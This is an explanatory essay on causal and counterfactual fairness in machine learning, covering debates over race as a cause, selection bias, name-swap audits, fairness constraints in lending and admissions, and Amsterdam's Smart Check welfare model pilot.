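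In practice, "changing an applicant's race" could mean changing the box she ticked on the form, the race a loan officer perceives her to be, or the family and neighbourhood she was born into. Her income and credit history would stay the same in the first two cases and probably differ in the third. Each version gives a different counterfactual, so the question is unclear until the analyst specifies which one is meant.

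Causal claims are somewhat easier to justify and test for sex at birth than for race. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that sex at birth is close to random across a whole population, so a country resembles a very large randomised trial. This comparison fails for race, because a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Anyone posing a counterfactual about the child's race has to decide whether these stay the same.

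### Categories that consist partly of their effects

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to the causal graphs themselves. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a graph represents a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first consider a graph that shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that if all Catholics went to a Saturday Shabbat service instead of Mass, "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have the same other effects. That seems absurd, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. They call this relation constitutive, as when two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it.

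They argue that sex and race work the same way. The usual graph of the Berkeley admissions has an arrow from sex to choice of department. But on their account, a society that steers women away from mathematics is partly defining what it means to be a woman there, so an analyst who removes that pattern and then measures the remaining "direct effect of sex" is no longer studying the same category.

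In a second example, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but rejecting women is discrimination, a different kind of wrong, because sex affects people's prospects in so many other parts of life. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discrimination too. The direct effect is therefore morally important because of the patterns that the analyst has set aside as indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to work out what constitutes a category before debating which ways of acting on it are unfair.

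This is a good account of why discrimination is worse than a whim, but it is less damaging to a counterfactual about one applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic can skip Mass without changing Catholicism, and a bank's counterfactual about one person can likewise leave the rest of society unchanged. The objection is strongest against questions about whole groups, such as how Berkeley would have treated women if they had applied to mathematics as often as men.

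Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which of three theories of race could make sense of the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Biological theories, which scientists have largely discredited, define races by inherited traits. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view Nora has no race to change. Constructivists hold that history and political power created racial categories, and that the concept is worth keeping in order to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness may fit only the biological theory.

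Constructivism about race doesn't by itself rule out causal claims, because a socially created category can still have effects. Citizenship exists only because of laws and institutions, yet a government can grant it to one person and see what changes in her life. Holland's problem is harder, because nobody can say as precisely what granting someone a different race would involve. Kasirzadeh and Smart's practical advice holds up better than the argument from constructivism. They want developers to state which view of race they have adopted, whom they consulted about it, what stays fixed in the imagined comparison, and what is lost when race becomes a single variable.

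### Perceived race, bundles and open assumptions

One reply to Holland is to study how a decision maker perceives a person's traits, rather than the traits themselves. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes this approach and illustrates it with studies of race in death penalty decisions. An experimenter can change a perception, for instance by putting a different name on a job application. The approach also defines the start of treatment as the moment the decision maker perceives the person's race, so everything before that moment counts as background.

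Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, some of which an experimenter can change. They recommend either exposing people to a racial cue and measuring their response, or comparing members of the same racial group who differ in one changeable element. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, endorses the idea but doubts that it manipulates race. On his reading, the experimenter changes the conditions in which people encounter race, which seems different from changing race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart also reject the appeal to perception, because people disagree about what they perceive race to be.

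For an audit of one employer, these doubts matter little. A manager who invites fewer people when the name on the application changes has treated applicants unfairly, whatever race ultimately is. But if the treatment is the perception of race at the moment of application, it cannot affect grades or test scores that the applicant already has. Fawkes and colleagues make the same point about sex. If the question is how the college would treat this applicant had she been male when she applied, the analyst should change her sex and leave her grades alone. This conflicts with counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues designed to correct the grades for what happened before the application.

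Loftus and colleagues defend the measure more modestly, saying that the counterfactual can be read solely as a comparison of two hypothetical people with identical background variables and different values of A. Writing out the equations opens the assumptions to criticism and makes it possible to show that the model is wrong, because later research may measure a factor that was hidden when the model was built.

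Silva is more impatient with the argument that race cannot be a cause in any meaningful sense because it has many aspects and no single intervention controls them all. He calls this argument an "old favorite zombie". Its conclusion doesn't follow, since one aspect of race can have effects even if race as a whole has no well-defined effect. Silva also repeats a jibe that many of the statisticians who deny that race is a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects SAT scores. The jibe is about motives and doesn't address Holland's argument.

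*Causal Agnosticism about Race* takes a third position, arguing that it is reasonable to suspend judgement about whether race is a cause because data on race often violate the conditions for inferring causation. This seems right for race as a single variable in a lending file, but it is less convincing for names on applications, where an experimenter can meet those conditions.

### Equations that no experiment can tell apart

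Suppose everyone agrees on what the intervention is. A researcher randomly assigns names to applications and sends them to an employer, who invites 60% of applicants with names typical of group a and 40% of those with names typical of group b. The average effect is 20 percentage points. But the employer sees each application under only one name, so at least three models fit the results.

| Share of applicants | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
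|---|---|---|---|
| Invited under either name | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Invited only with a name from group a | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Invited only with a name from group b | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Invited under neither name | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Affected by the name | 20% | 52% | 100% |

The name changes the result for a fifth of applicants in the first model and for every applicant in the third. A larger experiment would estimate the 60% and the 40% more precisely but still not separate the models, because no applicant's result is observed under both names. More generally, Loftus and colleagues explain that a trial can reveal the distribution of outcomes under each intervention, but many structural equations produce the same distributions while pairing the outcomes differently within each person. The earlier example of standardised test scores had the same problem, since the correlation between a person's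 two potential scores was unknown.

According to Silva, the statistician Philip Dawid calls such assumptions metaphysical, though he accepts that some problems need them. Many statisticians avoid the issue by studying only average effects. This approach is better suited to a health service counting recoveries than to a person complaining about one decision.

An analyst can instead report bounds. For the employer, the share of applicants whose result depends on the name lies between 20% and 100%. If we assume that a name from group a never hurts anyone, the share is exactly 20%. More detailed data can also narrow the range. Suppose 40% of applicants have degrees, and the employer invites all of them under either name but nobody without a degree under a name from group b. Then only the first model fits. Such intervals are an honest way to present the evidence, and Silva notes that they are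 becoming more common. However, a range from 20% to 100% is little help to a court.

### How far hidden factors could move the answer

A model can also be wrong because it leaves out a common cause. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to measure how much this matters. The paper applies it to the law-school data, using a model in which race affects both grades and LSAT scores, and grades also affect LSAT scores. The model assumes that nothing else affects both grades and LSAT scores, which would be false if, for example, expensive coaching improved both.

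The method first fits the model as it stands and trains a predictor on the residuals, as at Level 3. It then assumes that the unexplained parts of grades and LSAT scores have some correlation, such as 0.3, refits the equations, and calculates what each student's record would have been with a different race. It runs the original predictor on these records, and the average squared change in the prediction measures the unfairness due to the hidden factor. The analyst cannot learn the true correlation from the data, so they repeat the calculation for a range of values and ask experts which are plausible. With three or more features, a computer searches for the worst combination of correlations within a chosen limit.

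In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. A second test predicted the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, and gave a similar curve. In both tests the predictor remained less unfair than two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without.

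This result is encouraging but limited. Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions lay from the fair predictor's, not by how much they would change with a student's race, so the comparison is not like for like. The hidden factors in these tests also connected the features only with one another, not with race. If all the equations are linear and race is unrelated to the hidden factors, this confounding does no harm, because the errors in the estimated effects cancel out. A hidden factor related to race, such as parents' wealth, is a more serious threat, and the experiments did not vary it.

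It is also uncertain which arrows belong in the graph. Tests that vary the arrows, such as the 2026 test on artificial data described earlier, show an auditor which conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

### People who never applied

Fawkes and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even with the right variables. Almost all the causal fairness models they found assume that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute or shares a cause with it, and that the background variables are independent. Together these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that if the men in the data had been women, they would on average look like the women in the data. Randomisation guarantees this in a drug trial. Among law-school applicants, ignorability implies that every man who applied would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT had he been a woman, but in the 1950s many would not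 have.

One of their examples is an applicant with a disability that halves the time she can study. Suppose, for illustration, that the disability lowers anyone's score by 15 points, and that disabled people apply only if they do unusually well despite it. Disabled and non-disabled applicants might then both average 70. A model fitted to these applicants will estimate that the disability has no effect, and will treat a disabled applicant with 70 points as average. The correction therefore fails to help her, even though she would have scored 85 without the disability.

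Silva answers that counterfactual fairness does not require this treatment. A college can base its prediction on both of a person's potential scores. The disabled applicant scored 70 and would have scored 85 without the disability, for an average of 77.5. A non-disabled applicant who scored 70 would have scored 55 with the disability, for an average of 62.5. The disabled applicant therefore ranks higher, as she should. Silva says this requires only a model in which the disability never raises a score.

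Silva is right about the definition, but the college can calculate 85 and 55 only if it already knows about the 15 points. The model fitted only to applicants gives both people a score of 70 in both worlds. This satisfies Silva's assumption, since the disability raises nobody's score, and it ranks the two applicants equally. The objection therefore still applies to the usual way of fitting the model. To answer it, the college would need evidence about disabled people who never applied. Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important.

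Fawkes and colleagues also found a way to prove that some data sets cannot support the standard models. If ignorability holds both in the population and in the data, a woman's chance of being in the data, divided by the average chance for women, must equal the chance she would have had as a man, divided by the average chance for men. In the Adult data, a widely used set of US census records on income, men are about 2.1 times as likely as women to be included. People are included if they meet fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be about 210%, which is impossible. Therefore, no standard model can give the right counterfactuals for sex in these data. Nabi and Shpitser used the same records to test their path-specific method, which relies on similar assumptions.

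Distorted selection can stay within this limit, so passing the test would prove little. A census or a random sample of the whole population gives an analyst better support for causal claims. Fawkes and colleagues argue that with any other data, a standard model will achieve demographic parity among the people in the data but offer no causal guarantee.

### Swapping the name on an application

Audits that swap names avoid most of these difficulties by testing a narrower claim. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the name to suggest a different race or sex, and compares the results. With a human employer, the second application may arouse suspicion, so researchers usually vary names across employers and measure an average. With software, the auditor can see both results for the same application, so the problem of the three models does not arise.

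Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 applications through a hiring tool twice, changing only the names. The tool selects 300 applicants with the first set of names and 290 with the second, a gap of one percentage point. Yet 40 decisions could differ between the two versions, with 25 applicants selected only under the first name and 15 only under the second. If the tool uses a language model, it can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor must also repeat each version to estimate how many of the 40 decisions would have changed anyway.

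This measures the direct effect of a signal, not whether the rest of the application reflects race or sex. In the earlier example of applicants who lost two years of experience because of their names, both versions of an application would show the same short record, so a tool that ranks people only by years of experience would pass the audit. The bias audits that New York City requires instead compare selection rates among groups. These rates include the effects of earlier discrimination but mix them with the effects of every other difference between the groups.

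An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) criticises the wider practice of measuring discrimination as the effect of race that remains after accounting for inequality in housing, education and health. The criticism is fair when a name-swap audit is presented as a complete test of fairness. But the audit needs no theory of race to test whether a tool reacts to names.

Changing one field in a person's record can also produce an unrealistic profile. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, note that if an auditor changes a loan applicant's race but keeps her ZIP code, the combination may be rare in a segregated city. They instead pair each applicant with the most similar real applicant from the other group who had the same recorded outcome. They measure similarity by financial features such as income and credit score, and ignore address.

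It then compares how much each feature contributed to the two decisions, measuring both from the same baseline. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and her match earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. They earn $10,000 and $7,000 more than their own groups' averages, so income seems to count for more in the first case even if the model treats it identically. If both incomes are measured from $50,000, the figures are $10,000 and $12,000, which reflects the real difference in income. Using a shared baseline, Popoola and Sheppard tested lending models on German credit records and US mortgage data, among other datasets. Models that scored as fair on standard measures still weighed features differently for matched applicants.

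The matched person is not presented as a true counterfactual. The method treats income as a legitimate basis for comparison, so it cannot detect unfairness in how applicants came to earn their incomes. It also relies on recorded outcomes, which lenders lack for the people they refused.

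## Whether fairness constraints help the people they protect

A classifier can satisfy a fairness measure and still leave the people the measure is meant to protect worse off. For example, a bank that approves more members of a group to achieve demographic parity may give some of them loans they can't repay. Several researchers therefore want to judge decision rules by their consequences. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, criticise common fairness definitions on this basis. They admit that this approach is hard to apply, because outcomes are uncertain, people value them differently, and someone has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

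### Thresholds based on costs and benefits

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, work out such a rule for courts that detain or release defendants before trial. They define the utility of a rule as

violent crimes prevented − c × people detained

where c is the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes. Detaining a person whose risk is p therefore adds p − c. If two detentions are as bad as one violent crime, c is 0.5, and the court should detain everyone whose risk is above 50%.

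They prove that the best rule overall applies this one threshold to everyone. The best rule that satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each group, such as 10% for white defendants and 20% for black defendants.

The court in the earlier example, which knew everyone's true risk, could equalise false positive rates by detaining 20 more low-risk people. This would prevent 4 crimes but do as much harm as 10, a net loss equivalent to 6 crimes. Releasing about 33 high-risk people instead would give a net loss of about 3. In data from Broward County, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and their co-authors found that fairness constraints could substantially reduce public safety, and that maximising safety alone could produce stark racial disparities.

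The formula treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, and it ignores long-term effects. If a court publishes its value of c, critics can at least dispute that number. But the formula doesn't account for how harms are divided between groups. A college can add other goals to it, such as a diverse student body, which Corbett-Davies and Goel accept as a reason for group-specific standards.

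### Graduates, diversity and Pareto dominance

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel compare causal fairness measures with this approach. They simulated 100,000 college applicants, a third of them from a target racial group, and gave the college places for half. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and test scores. Their equations imply average scores of 51 in the target group and 60 in the other. The college sees only race and score, and values each student it admits at

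chance of graduating if admitted + λ (for members of the target group only)

The non-negative number λ is the weight placed on diversity. If λ is 1/4, admitting four people from the target group adds as much value as one graduate.

Members of an admissions board may disagree about λ. A policy is Pareto dominated if there is another policy, fitting the same number of places, that every member considers at least as good and at least one considers better. It is strongly dominated if every member prefers the alternative. Suppose the college rejects a target-group applicant with an 80% chance of graduating and admits another from the same group with a 60% chance. Swapping them would leave diversity unchanged and raise the expected number of graduates, so every member would support the swap. Only policies that admit the strongest applicants within each group, using one threshold per group, can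 avoid being dominated.

In the simulation, every policy that satisfied a causal measure was strongly dominated, meaning that another policy would have given the college both more graduates and more students from the target group. The gap was largest for counterfactual fairness and for a path-specific version that forbids race from influencing admission through test scores. Both required a lottery in which every applicant had a 50% chance of admission. Admitting the top-scoring half of each group would give the target group as many places as the lottery and produce more graduates. The college could then give the target group a few more places and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

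A theorem extends the result beyond the simulation. With two groups there are two thresholds, but the number of places is fixed, so the college can choose only one threshold freely. Counterfactual equalised odds imposes two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate if admitted and one for those who would not. Adjusting the thresholds can satisfy one condition, but the other then holds only by coincidence and would no longer hold if the applicant pool changed slightly.

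Similar reasoning applies to principal fairness and path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these measures is strongly dominated. "Almost every" is used in the technical sense in which a dart almost never hits the exact centre of a board. The theorem also assumes that applicants' values to the college are spread smoothly, without large clumps at one value. Counterfactual predictive parity imposes fewer conditions, and a policy that satisfies it can sometimes avoid being dominated, though not in the simulated college.

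The theorem does not establish how much a college would lose. A policy that satisfies a measure exactly might reduce the number of graduates only slightly, and one that satisfies it approximately might not be dominated at all. The lottery is more troubling because the loss in that case is large.

### How counterfactual fairness can lead to a lottery

The proof starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission, say 80%. Counterfactual fairness requires her average chance over all the scores she might have had in the other group to be 80% too. No one's chance is higher than 80%, so the average can reach 80% only if each of those scores gives an 80% chance. If every score was possible for her, everyone in the other group must have an 80% chance.

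For any other applicant from her group, the average chance over the scores he might have had in the other group is 80%, so his actual chance must be 80% as well. Everyone therefore has the same chance, and the number of places reduces it to 50%.

The college can still use information that race does not affect. For example, if it recorded age, it could admit people by age but not by test score, which would hardly improve on the lottery. Path-specific measures that compare averages over broader sets of applicants avoid the lottery, but the resulting policies are usually still dominated.

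Another exception occurs when changing race shifts every score by the same amount. If the shift is nine points, each applicant has only one possible score in the other group, and with thresholds of 51 and 60, everyone gets the same decision they would have gotten in the other group. The Level 3 method of Kusner and colleagues assumes a constant shift. Rank matching also gives each person a single counterfactual score, so it avoids the lottery.

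Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact shifts to be rare, because race probably affects scores in complex ways. When only race and scores are available, counterfactual fairness gives a useful rule only if actual and counterfactual scores match one-to-one, which no data can confirm.

### Predictions, decisions and disputed goals

Silva distinguishes predictions from decisions. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of first-year grades, then consider other goals, such as admitting a minimum number of students from a particular background, when it allocates places. Counterfactual fairness was not designed for this second step, in which admitting one applicant leaves fewer places for others.

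This answers part of the objection about dominance, since the college's final decisions need not satisfy counterfactual fairness. But the lottery problem remains, because the same averaging argument applies to a predicted grade. If the college calculates that grade from race and test score alone, and any score was possible in the other group, every applicant must get the same prediction.

The dominance theorem also assumes that board members rank applicants within each racial group in the same order and agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, though they may differ about the value of diversity. The simulation ranks people by their chance of graduating if admitted and ignores their chance of graduating if refused. In the simulation, an applicant of average preparation in the target group has a 38% chance of earning a degree if refused and 50% if admitted. For a very well-prepared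 applicant, the figures are 92% and 95%. A board member who wants admissions to produce the most additional degrees might prefer the first applicant, while a colleague who wants a high graduation rate would prefer the second.

If the whole board ranked people by how much admission helps them, the theorem would still apply, using that ranking. It does not apply to a board divided between the two rankings, or to members who value fair treatment for its own sake. The result is therefore a strong argument against using these measures to pursue shared goals, but it does not settle disputes about what the goals should be.

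### What happens after the loan

Another way to judge a constraint is to look at what happens to people after the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that chooses the most profitable lending policy, with or without a fairness constraint. Borrowers gain credit score points if they repay and lose points if they default. The average change in a group's scores shows whether lending helped the group.

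Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000, so the bank breaks even when a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. Repaying adds 50 points to the borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 100, so a borrower's score rises on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%. In group b, 20% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 70% chance and 60% have a 40% chance. In group a, which is nine times as large, 70% have a 95% chance and the rest have a 40% chance.

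| Policy | Share of group b given loans | Average change in group b's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | +7 |
| Best for group b | 40% | +8 |
| Point at which gains and losses cancel | 60% | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 70% | −4 |
| Equal opportunity | 79% | −7.4 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to 70% of group a and 20% of group b. Under demographic parity, it could lower group a's rate or raise group b's to equalize the rates. Because group a is so much larger, raising group b's rate costs the bank less, even though many of the new borrowers will default. Equal opportunity does even more harm in this example. Many of the people in group b who would repay are among those with a 40% chance of repaying, so the bank has to lend to most people with that chance to match group a's true positive rate.

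Liu and colleagues prove that either constraint can improve a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, and that neither is always better than the other. If the two groups' score distributions differ only in their average, equal opportunity can, under some conditions, avoid the harm that parity causes. But equal opportunity can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a constraint. In the model, maximising profit without a constraint never lowers a group's average score, provided that the chance of repayment the bank needs to expect a profit is higher than the chance a borrower needs to expect a better score.

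The case for constraints is stronger when the bank underestimates a group's chance of repaying. If the group b applicants it rates at 40% really have a 70% chance, demographic parity raises the group's average score by 9.5 points. A regulator therefore needs to know how accurate the bank's estimates are before it can tell whether parity will help.

Silva raises a similar worry about a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair score may get her a loan, but the prejudice will still make her business more likely to fail. Silva proposes that institutions bear more of the burden of failure, for example through public or charitable funds, tax incentives for banks, or easy transfers for students who struggle on a demanding course. In the lending example, suppose a public guarantee reduced the loss after a default from 100 points to 25. Even borrowers with a 40% chance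 of repaying would then gain five points on average, and parity would raise group b's average by 15.5 points. Taxpayers would bear some of the cost, which may be fair if society caused the higher risk.

The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan does not affect anyone's score. Longer-term models can be more favourable to constraints. Liu and colleagues cite work by Hu and Chen (2018), in which demographic parity in a temporary labour market leads to an equitable outcome in the permanent one. Penn and Patty describe a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues about people deciding whether to obey a rule. If the evidence about them is equally informative in each group, the classifier that produces the most compliance has equal error rates across groups without any fairness constraint.

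### Equality by making one group worse off

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that developers often satisfy fairness constraints by making one group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. The equalised-odds correction described earlier, which randomly rejected good borrowers in the better-predicted group, is an example.

In the lending example, levelling down occurs if the two groups are the same size. The bank then finds it cheaper to reduce lending to group a, and the most profitable equal approval rate is 40%. For every 100 applicants in group a, 30 people with a 95% chance of repaying lose their loans. Group a's average gain falls by almost 13 points, while group b's rises by one.

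In this calculation, the bank already knows each applicant's chance of repaying, so the earlier defence of equalised odds, that such losses push the bank to predict better, is weak here. A better rule would require the bank to approve at least 40% of each group. The bank would still lend to 70% of group a, and group b would get the approval rate that helps it most. The bank would give up $10,000 of expected profit for every 100 applicants in group b.

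Liu and colleagues make a similar proposal, to maximise the disadvantaged group's improvement while capping the bank's lost profit. Both approaches require a reliable estimate of how loans affect people, and both can leave a gap between groups. Someone who thinks the gap itself is unjust will not be satisfied, but can still object to closing it by refusing loans to good borrowers.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

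Amsterdam tested a fairness correction on real applicants. The city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, in 2019. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age.

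Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with the city's help. The newsroom's figures for the original version show why the choice of measure mattered. A positive prediction means the model flagged an application for investigation.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
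| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the "false positive share" (second row), the percentage of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The false positive rate (third row) is the percentage flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate. Equalising the share does not equalise the rate, because in these data about 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

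The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to applications from Western nationals that had needed investigation and applications from non-Western nationals that had not, and less weight to the rest. This almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between the two groups. However, the gap in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged grew, and so did an existing bias against full-time parents.

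In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process.

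Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged so many people, but not the reversal. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's threshold was probably too low. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, because each group had few applications. The pilot shows that equality between groups in test data may not last once a model is in use, even when a city checks carefully. It doesn't show that the fairness correction made the model worse, because the city did not run an uncorrected version alongside the corrected one.

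Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Someone who judges policies by their consequences would have compared the model with the caseworkers, not with a perfectly fair process. By that comparison, stopping was still reasonable, because the model flagged more people for investigation without finding errors more reliably.

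Some critics rejected the purpose of the model. In 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), the researcher Hilde Weerts suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. If that algorithm flagged someone by mistake, they might receive an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.
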